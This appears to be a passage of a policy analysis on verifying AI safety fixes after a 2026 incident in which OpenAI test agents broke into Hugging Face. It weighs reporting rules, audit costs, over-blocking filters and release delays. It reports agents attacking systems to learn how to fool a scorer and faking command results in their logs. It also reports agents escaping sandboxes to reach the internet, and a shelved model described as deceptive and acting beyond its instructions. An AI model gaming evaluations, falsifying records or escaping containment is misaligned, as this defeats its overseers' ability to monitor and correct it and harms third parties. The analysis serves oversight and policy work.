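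OpenAI's best-known figure, the hundredfold fall in the tendency to compromise off-limits systems, reflects the settings it uses in its products rather than a repair. OpenAI reported falls of this size for both ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, but called the Codex result preliminary. The figures suggest that customers were probably safer than the incident implied, but OpenAI left out the original rate and the number of runs. If the original rate were 20%, a hundredfold fall would leave 0.2%, or about 20 agents in every 10,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this test.

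OpenAI made two further checks by replaying records of the incident. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had to catch, and the next incident may look different.

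An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. Under the new procedure, teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The alert on 27 June was real, and the responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but wrongly thought the test could safely continue. The 30-minute rule might not have changed that decision, so the promised rules on who may stop a test, and for what reasons, matter more.

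### What outsiders could check

OpenAI gave outside reviewers unusually good access to the incident, but not to the repairs. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers spent six days at the company. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI paid them no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The reviewers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned remediation. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down.

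The reviewers still improved the record. OpenAI first gave them a selected set of about 285 transcripts. After the reviewers pointed out that the data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, to confirm that the transcripts covered most of the activity.

The reviewers' account differs from OpenAI's in ways that affect the fix. OpenAI wrote that the agents had looked for the test's answers online. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If that is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

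Second, OpenAI reported that tampering had not affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the reviewers found faked command results in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%. The fakes they found were all small trials, and the agents' preparations remained visible, but the reviewers could have missed more sophisticated ones. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the reviewers received. Neither side settled this in August, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking its claims was not part of their job. Since OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on records of what agents do, an outside examiner should test whether agents can falsify those records.

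OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings, and worked with JFrog to reproduce the flaws in JFrog's software and validate the patches. The patches come closest to an externally verified repair, although JFrog was checking changes to its own product. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the wider plan, but both belong to the organisation whose work they reviewed.

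Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents, any computer code, and the agents' messages, though its staff had shown some of those messages at a conference three weeks earlier. Hugging Face's account of the attack was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. The METR and Redwood review filled part of this gap by addressing the prompts and quoting the agents at length.

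Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had not addressed what OpenAI knew and when, or why it continued the test after the early warnings. In its report, OpenAI gives dates for several of those warnings and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but it does not explain why staff thought the test could continue in June. Without that explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether the new response procedures would correct the mistake.

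### Helping the next attacker

The Hugging Face incident showed how quickly attackers can reuse what they find. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. Human attackers could use a careless public report in much the same way.

Companies that find software flaws usually deal with this by telling the software's maker, waiting for a patch and then publishing. OpenAI largely followed that order with JFrog. A victim can sometimes release a lot of detail fairly soon. Hugging Face published its more technical account on 29 July, about two weeks after the attack ended.

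Delaying publication helps less when the weakness lies in a model's behaviour. A developer may block one way around a safeguard while close variants still work, so full publication may never become safe. The best course is probably to publish the type of failure, how often it occurred before and after the fix, and how the company tested the fix, but to give the working attack only to people who need it to check the fix. Readers would then have to trust those people to report honestly on what remained secret.

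Secrecy also keeps useful warnings from other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had agents break out of tests, yet California cannot forward one company's incident report to another. LawAI recommends letting Cal OES send confidential alerts to developers exposed to the same vulnerability. These alerts would help when several companies use the same flawed software, but a company may hesitate to tell the state about a weakness in how it trains its models if a rival might learn of it.

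### Trade secrets and redaction

Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and even simple numbers may help competitors. For these reasons, OpenAI withheld some figures from the METR and Redwood report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private version. The reviewers paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They stated at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

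That statement makes the redactions much easier to accept, because the people who made it had seen the missing material. SB 53 has a weaker rule for the safety documents developers must publish. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes the kind of material removed and explains why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The rule discourages needless cuts, but the company writes the explanation, and readers cannot tell whether the missing passage would have changed their minds.

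Outside reviewers may also soften their reports to keep their access. Greenblatt and the two METR researchers acknowledged that they had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure, because a company could not shut out reviewers who had criticized it.

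Filing a confidential report with a regulator avoids much of the bargaining over what to publish, because officials can read the full account while the public sees a summary. But California's current reports contain so little that confidentiality mostly protects a few sentences. A confidential report also helps customers and other affected people only if officials understand it and can act on it.

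### Lawsuits, and protection for those who report

An honest account of a failure can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at most two days before the company published its technical report, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. LawAI sees a plausible but difficult case for applying the main federal anti-hacking law to such incidents, and wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents. If Congress did so, a candid description of missed warnings could help prove recklessness.

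The EU's Code of Practice gives companies limited protection, because reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU could go further and shield reporting companies from sanctions, as happens in aviation.

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with a recent violation on record cannot claim it.

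A similar scheme for AI might have revealed the events of May and June before the main attack on Hugging Face, because junior staff could have reported them without waiting for managers to decide that they were serious. It would have been less useful in July, when the agents had already broken into another company's systems, because the aviation scheme's protection does not cover accidents.

Anonymity would also be much harder to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of the test or the software might identify the one involved. Protection from one regulator does not stop an injured company from suing or another state's attorney general from investigating. A law could bar regulators from using the report as evidence but let them act on facts they discover in other ways. Companies would then have one less reason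 to stay silent, but could still be held responsible for the harm.

### Rewards for not looking

A duty to report whatever a company finds can discourage it from looking for problems. Under SB 53, large developers also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. LawAI points out that the developers choose which assessments to carry out, so a company that examines its models less thoroughly has less to report. The deadlines for reporting incidents create a similar problem, because they start only when someone discovers an incident. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

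Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that embarrassment does not always have this effect. Anthropic searched its own records because of OpenAI's announcement, and it disclosed what it found. In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. But these responses came while the public was paying close attention, and a law also has to work when the public is not.

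LawAI proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or attacking another system, whether or not it causes harm. Companies would also report near misses. These rules would have covered the July attack without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk, and probably the events of May. They would produce more reports of minor events, so Cal OES would need enough skilled staff to identify the serious incidents.

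Monitoring costs far more than filling in a form. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if stricter rules eventually applied to more companies, they could shield established developers from smaller competitors. That risk is a reason to keep a revenue threshold for expensive duties such as monitoring. It is a weaker reason to exempt small developers from sending a short notice when their models break into someone else's computers.

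Arnold and Llerena propose another way to limit the burden. When a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the company could send a simple notice at once and the details after resolving the incident. The second report would be the natural place to describe the repair, including what the company changed, which tests it ran before and after, what remains unfinished and when it expects to finish. OpenAI's August report already covers much of this, but not the test results or the dates.

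California may expand its rules. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations, which include broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and use. LawAI's proposal would also let Cal OES demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved with help from outside experts, and direct a developer to investigate specific questions. Officials could use those powers to ask whether a fix had worked and check the answer.

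## What checking costs in money, staff and lost usefulness

A regulator that asks a developer whether a fix worked needs staff who can judge the answer, and the developer needs staff to provide it. Checking an ordinary repair probably costs a few million dollars, which is a minor expense for the largest AI companies but a significant one for a small company. Two other losses can be larger. Users lose useful functions when a fix blocks too much, and the company loses time waiting for a result.

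### What governments expect to spend

California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The money would have paid for consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law, or about $250,000 a year per post. The department made the estimate itself and told legislators it needed new funding for the work, so it had little reason to underestimate.

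The estimate is for a stricter bill than the one that passed. In July 2025, SB 53 still required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators later dropped the audits to meet opponents' objections. They also gave Cal OES the job of receiving incident reports. Even under the July version, the department would have received only summaries of audits that developers had commissioned, and it could not have tested many repairs itself on $2 million a year.

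A regulator with the power to intervene costs at least ten times as much. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create a state AI safety commission that would certify companies' safety plans, conduct audits and issue emergency orders. The office put the cost at "tens of millions of dollars annually" and expected AI companies to cover it through registration fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. Under that charge, a company earning $1 billion in the state could owe up to $5 million a year.

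The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025), an early fiscal analysis of the state's law on outside assessors, described the Department of Justice's likely costs as "unknown, potentially significant". The version that Governor Newsom eventually signed sets up a voluntary framework, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, so a developer that objects to the expense can stay out.

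### The price of checking one repair

These estimates cover government offices and don't isolate the cost of checking a single repair, most of which the developer would bear. Outside assessors' fees depend on how long the assessment takes and how much access they have. Brundage and colleagues expect deeper audits to cost more because they take more of the auditors' and the company's time. Deeper audits also need better protection for secrets, such as showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well, but their organisations also stand to gain if demand for it grows.

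Business groups argue that few people are qualified to audit AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). These groups have an interest in saying so because their members would have to pay for mandatory audits, but a shortage of assessors would raise fees. TechNet also warns that different schemes in California, Ohio and Connecticut could impose conflicting standards on companies. An amendment proposed in July 2026 addressed part of that objection by letting companies reuse audits prepared for similar rules.

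A rough calculation shows how the costs might add up. Suppose four outside examiners spend ten weeks checking a new filter or a retrained model, while eight of the developer's staff prepare material, answer questions and rerun tests full-time. Suppose also that each person costs $10,000 a week, about twice the average for the California department, because AI specialists are expensive. The figure for model use is the value of the free use OpenAI gave reviewers from METR and Redwood Research. The figures for secure access and legal work are guesses.

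| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside examiners | 4 people for 10 weeks | $400,000 |
| The developer's own staff | 8 people for 10 weeks | $800,000 |
| Model use for tests and analysis | As in the Hugging Face review | $400,000 |
| Secure access | Workspace, controlled accounts, supervision | $250,000 |
| Legal review and reports | Outside lawyers and staff time | $150,000 |
| Total | | $2 million |

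A $2 million check of one repair would take 0.02% of annual spending at a developer that spends $10 billion a year, and 2% at one that spends $100 million. Four such checks in a year would take 8% of the smaller company's spending. The smaller company bears a larger share because the examiners' work depends on the failure, and its faulty filter may take just as long to examine as a large company's.

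In practice, part of the cost would grow with the company, since a larger one has more products and more records. If *F* is the fixed cost, *S* is the developer's total spending and *v* is the part of the cost that rises in proportion to spending, then:

share of spending = *F*/*S* + *v*

With *F* at $2 million and *v* at 0.05%, the large developer pays 0.07% of its spending and the small one pays 2.05%. The fixed part still makes up nearly all of what the small developer pays.

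The cost also depends on the repair. Two examiners might need a week, or $20,000 of outside labour, to confirm a rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025. Testing for rare failures can cost far more. Ruling out a failure rate above *p* with 95% confidence takes about 3/*p* tests with no failures, which cost about 3*c*/*p* if each test costs *c*. At one cent per question, an examiner could rule out a failure rate above one in a million for $30,000. If each test is a long agent task that costs $100 to run, ruling out a rate above one in a thousand costs $300,000, and one in a million costs $300 million. For agents, the budget therefore limits how rare a failure an examiner can rule out, and the limit is much tighter for a small developer. The $300 million test would equal 3% of the large developer's yearly spending and three times the small developer's.

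### What audits of financial controls have cost

The closest large precedent is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess each year whether their internal controls keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test the controls and give an opinion. Investors therefore don't have to rely on the company's word that its safeguards work, and verifying an AI repair has the same aim. But accountants had an established profession and settled methods when the rule took effect, and AI assessors have neither.

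Early forecasts of the cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley were much too low. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, predicted an average of $91,000 a year per company before auditors' fees. In a survey of 217 companies, first-year costs averaged $4.36 million, 39% more than the $3.14 million the companies had expected, according to CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive*. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* divides that total into $1.34 million of internal costs, $1.72 million for other outside help and $1.30 million in auditors' fees. The companies had average revenue of $5 billion, so they spent less than 0.1% of revenue. Financial Executives International, which ran the survey, represents the people who had to do the work, so it had reason to publicise high costs.

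Excluding auditors' fees, these companies spent more than thirty times what the SEC had forecast, although they were larger than most. If an AI repair also cost thirty times its $2 million estimate, it would cost $60 million. The developer spending $10 billion a year could still afford that, at 0.6% of its spending, but a single repair would take 60% of the annual budget of the developer spending $100 million.

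Costs later fell. The SEC acknowledged that people generally considered them "unexpectedly high", and in 2007 regulators introduced reforms to reduce them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that oversees auditors, dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) found average costs of $1.7 million for 2007, about 60% below the first-year figure, though different companies answered each survey. Costs had already begun to fall before the reforms, so experience probably explains part of the drop.

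More recent evidence comes from *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress. In its sample of 98 companies, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first needed the outside audit of its controls, and generally levelled off afterwards. But a checking rule can evidently become more expensive without any change to its text. One member of a company's audit committee told GAO that auditors' hours spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and fees from about $900,000 to $3 million, though the company had not grown to match. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Industry representatives blamed the board's inspections, which they said led auditors to document more.

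Small companies paid a much larger share of their revenue in audit fees. GAO found in 2006, as Fox News reported, that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. This ninefold gap is far smaller than the hundredfold gap in the AI calculation, which suggests that auditors do less work at smaller companies. Still, costs rise much more slowly than revenue. According to a 2023 survey that GAO cites, internal costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at those with more. Researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2006 that the higher costs had prompted more small companies to leave the stock market.

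### What companies and investors got for the money

In the first-year survey, 94% of responding companies said the costs of section 404 exceeded the benefits, even though 55% believed it gave investors more confidence in a company's accounts. But the respondents were executives, who see the full cost, and not investors, who get much of the benefit. AI developers would be in a similar position to those executives, because many of the people protected by a working safeguard are neither their customers nor their shareholders.

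Investors do appear to value the outside opinion. When a company tells investors that its controls are effective and an audited report then reveals serious weaknesses, its cost of capital rises by 0.93 percentage points on average, according to PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control*. SEC staff also concluded in 2011 that section 404 made financial reporting more reliable. They found no specific evidence that the savings from further exemptions would justify the loss of investor protection, as Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reports.

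The audits still miss a great deal. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Comparisons between audited and exempt companies are mixed. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.7% of mid-sized audited companies made serious corrections each year, compared with 2.5% of small exempt companies and 4% of young companies with a temporary exemption, though the young companies may have had weaker accounting to begin with.

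The government has gradually exempted more companies from the audit requirement. It delayed the requirement several times for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, then exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted more companies with low revenue. One biotechnology company expected its exemption to save about $1 million in 2020 and planned to spend the money on research.

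In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption, under which about 81% of companies that file on domestic forms would need no outside audit of their controls, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Those companies account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, so most of investors' money would stay in companies whose controls are audited. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that Congress meant the exemption for newly listed companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make exemption the permanent default. With a similar exemption for AI developers, audits would cover most of the danger only if the largest companies posed most of it.

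### Useful functions lost to over-blocking

The estimates for SB 53 and the ballot initiative don't count what users lose when a safeguard blocks harmless requests. That loss can be large. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier placed a request in the blocked area, the system passed it to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology, so users got less capable answers even to everyday questions about symptoms or lab results.

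Anthropic made the filter so broad because the same knowledge can serve good and bad purposes. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can present dangerous work as ordinary research like this. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help, and that building a more precise filter before release would delay the model by "weeks or months", so it chose to inconvenience people with biology questions to let everyone else use the model sooner.

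In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that tell the classifier what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's own testing, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often.

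If the system had diverted nearly every biology question at launch, an 85% cut would leave about 15% still diverted. If one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, the launch filter would have diverted almost 10,000 questions for each dangerous one, and the new filter would divert about 1,500. Many of the remaining diversions are deliberate. Anthropic still diverts work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The people who could gain most from the model's skill in biology therefore still can't use it. Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers access, and already offers life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models.

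Anthropic sells Fable 5 and benefits when customers hear that it blocks less. The company gave a figure for the drop in diverted requests, but none to support its statement that the filter can still catch dangerous ones. An examiner would need both figures, because any company can reduce false alarms by blocking fewer requests of every kind, including dangerous ones.

A requirement to prove a fix could also make over-blocking worse. A filter that blocks every biology question will pass any test made up only of dangerous questions, and a company in a hurry has good reason to choose it. Examiners can discourage this by including harmless requests in the test and reporting how many the filter blocks. They would need biologists to sort the borderline cases, which adds to the cost of the check, but without those cases a developer could score better by making its product less useful.

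### Whether a large company would simply pay the fine

Critics of small fines argue that a large company would treat them as a cost of doing business. The penalties in SB 53 show what would happen if a state set similar fines for failing to verify a fix, which SB 53 itself does not require. In 2025, legislators cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for its stricter duties from $100 million to $500 million.

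A company that cares only about money will pay for a check if it costs less than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. The table applies this rule to a check costing $2 million and a company with $10 billion in revenue, a tenth of it from California. The California share is used for the ballot initiative, which would allow fines of up to 20% of California revenue for certain violations.

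| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Chance of being caught above which checking is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $1 million | 0.01% | None: the fine is always cheaper |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.03% | 67% |
| SB 53 in July 2025 | $10 million | 0.1% | 20% |
| California ballot initiative | $200 million | 2% | 1% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | 0.7% |

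The critics are right about a single violation in California, and probably about New York too, since regulators are unlikely to catch as many as two-thirds of violations. They are wrong about the EU, where even a small chance of the maximum fine would justify the check. Fines can also accumulate, so a penalty of $1 million for each day without a required check would reach $365 million in a year. Companies cannot treat some penalties as a business expense. The ballot initiative would make certain executives personally liable for knowing violations and would allow prison sentences of two to six years for some wilful conduct.

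A company may also lose more from the publicity than from the fine. If investors reacted to a failed AI repair as they do to newly revealed accounting weaknesses, a company with $10 billion of capital would pay about $93 million a year more for that capital. That reaction is uncertain because investors have much less experience judging AI safeguards. The largest developers do not seem to regard outside audits as a serious expense. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits of large developers. They can't have expected the audits to hold back small competitors, since the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

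Lost sales are a stronger reason to avoid a check. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.1 million an hour, slightly more than California's maximum fine for one violation. If the company has to keep an important model off the market for several weeks during the check, it could easily lose more than the $2 million the check costs.

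## What delay costs, and whether it hands the lead to rivals

A safety check can delay a model's first release, the return of a model that its developer has withdrawn, the company's own use of a model, or the research that staff would otherwise be doing. A late release hurts customers, whereas a company that can't use its newest model internally may fall behind in building the next one.

### How long companies have waited

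OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI probably could not remove the unauthorised behaviour without losing some of the persistence that customers want.

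OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If it replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited two to six weeks longer than planned, depending on the planned October release date. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

GPT-6 Astra had also faced extra checks. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating, which means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes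 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that by 11 September customers were using the model so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The extra work before release therefore took five weeks at most and did not visibly reduce demand.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows releases, but its position is that this gives the company more confidence to proceed. OpenAI described its new safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

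Government review can add to the delay. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. A company that submits a finished model while preparing its launch may lose much less than 30 days. Compliance is voluntary, but within weeks Tech Brew judged that the review looked less optional than that. It quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called government vetting "not our preferred long term model".

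Delays to internal use are harder for outsiders to see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August, and the company gave no date for resuming it. A second pause, covering the training and evaluation of its most capable models, lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research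 model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

Safety work slows research even when no model is on hold, because the people who build secure test environments are often the people who would have run the experiments. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish how many staff or days this involved. It did report that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a ten-day job would take about twelve days if the company had no spare chips.

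| What waits | Case in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First release | From the planned debut of GPT-6.1 Astra to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Two to six weeks |
| Return of a withdrawn model | Anthropic's Fable 5 | 18 days |
| Internal use | OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| Internal use | OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation from 20 September | 11 days |
| Research | OpenAI's work on securing its research systems | Not published |

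The companies spent most of this time on repairs and their own tests, and no law required OpenAI to wait. An outside check would lengthen these periods unless the examiners worked alongside the engineers. The table is therefore a better guide to how long a company takes to meet its own standard than to how long outside approval would take.

### When a check is worth the wait

Whether to wait for a check depends on five quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the fix is bad, *d* the chance that the check catches a bad fix, *H* the harm that a bad fix would cause, *V* the value of the model per day and *T* the number of days lost. The check is worth its delay when

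*q* × *d* × *H* > *V* × *T*

Suppose a company has repaired the filter on its best model and keeps the model offline for ten days while outsiders test the repair. The model is worth $10 million a day, so the wait costs $100 million. The repair has a 20% chance of being bad, and the test has a 50% chance of catching a bad repair, which would otherwise cause $2 billion of harm. The test therefore avoids 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $200 million, of expected harm, twice the cost of waiting. It would no longer be worthwhile if it took more than 20 days, or if a bad repair would cause less than $1 billion of harm.

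A 20% chance of a bad repair is not a pessimistic guess. OpenAI's first repair in July failed within about a day of the company resuming its tests, and the September pause followed another gap. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when OpenAI later had its strongest models attack its rebuilt research environments, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. But these were all infrastructure repairs meant to contain the AI models that are best at hacking, and the figure for a rollback should be much lower.

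An older model can change whether a delay is worth its cost. If customers can get 80% of the value from the previous version, each day of waiting costs $2 million instead of $10 million. The ten-day check then costs $20 million, and even a 100-day check would break even. Customers had GPT-6 Astra to use while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The older model has to be free of the fault, which is most likely when a recent update introduced it.

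The harm is usually the least certain number, because nobody can measure whether a disaster that has never happened has a 1% or a 5% chance of happening. That difference can decide whether a check is worthwhile. Suppose a bad repair would normally cause $20 million of damage but has a 5% chance of causing a disaster costing $40 billion. The expected harm is about $2 billion, and the check looks worthwhile. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, the expected harm falls to about $420 million. The check then avoids $42 million of expected harm, which is less than the $100 million cost of a ten-day wait at $10 million a day.

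| Case | Expected harm avoided | Cost of ten days | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $2 billion | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Same harm, older model available | $200 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 1% chance of disaster | $42 million | $100 million | No |
| 1% chance of disaster, older model available | $42 million | $20 million | Yes |

Having an older model to fall back on lowers the chance of disaster at which waiting is worthwhile from about 2.5% to below 0.5%, so people who disagree about the risk can more easily agree to wait. A company can therefore reduce the losses from safety checks in advance by keeping its previous model ready to return to service.

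The same arithmetic can help decide how long a check should last. In the first example, *q* × *H* is $400 million, so raising the chance of catching a bad repair from 50% to 60% is worth $40 million. If that takes another week, the company loses $70 million, more than the improvement is worth, and should stop checking. With the older model in place, the extra week costs only $14 million and is worth taking. The comparison should also include two smaller costs of checking. A check may wrongly reject a good repair, and when it rightly rejects a bad one, the model stays offline while engineers try again.

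A company and a government will put different numbers into the rule. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the check in the first example is worth $20 million to it and costs $100 million, so it will skip a check that the public would want. The company and the government will also value the model differently, because when customers switch to a rival's product for ten days, the company loses revenue but the customers lose only the difference in value between the two products.

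### How much time a check costs against rivals

Opponents of mandatory checks argue that the delay would let rivals take the lead. This is a serious danger only if the checks take long enough to matter, rivals avoid them, the lost weeks grow into a larger disadvantage, and the world is less safe if the current leaders fall behind. Each condition can be true to some degree, so the danger depends partly on how long the checks take and what they delay.

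AI progress is fast enough that two weeks can matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a company two weeks behind an otherwise equal rival competes against a model that can handle tasks about 8% longer, and at six weeks the difference is 27%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year, so falling two weeks behind is equivalent to losing roughly 7% of a company's computing power. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), such improvements have contributed more to recent gains in capability than growth in computing power has.

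These figures apply to a company that stops all its research. Checking a repaired product usually stops much less work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers and still released its successor within weeks, because it could keep working on the next model. The pauses in training probably slowed progress more than shelving the release did. A law that required proof of a fix before a model returned to the public would mainly put sales at risk, while a law that froze the company's internal work until an examiner approved it could lose the company its lead.

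The delay also depends on how often checks happen. Four two-week checks a year add up to eight weeks if none overlap, and a company that had to prove every minor adjustment would fall behind quickly. The first premise therefore holds for broad rules that apply to internal research, but only weakly for occasional checks on serious failures in released products.

### Which rivals would escape

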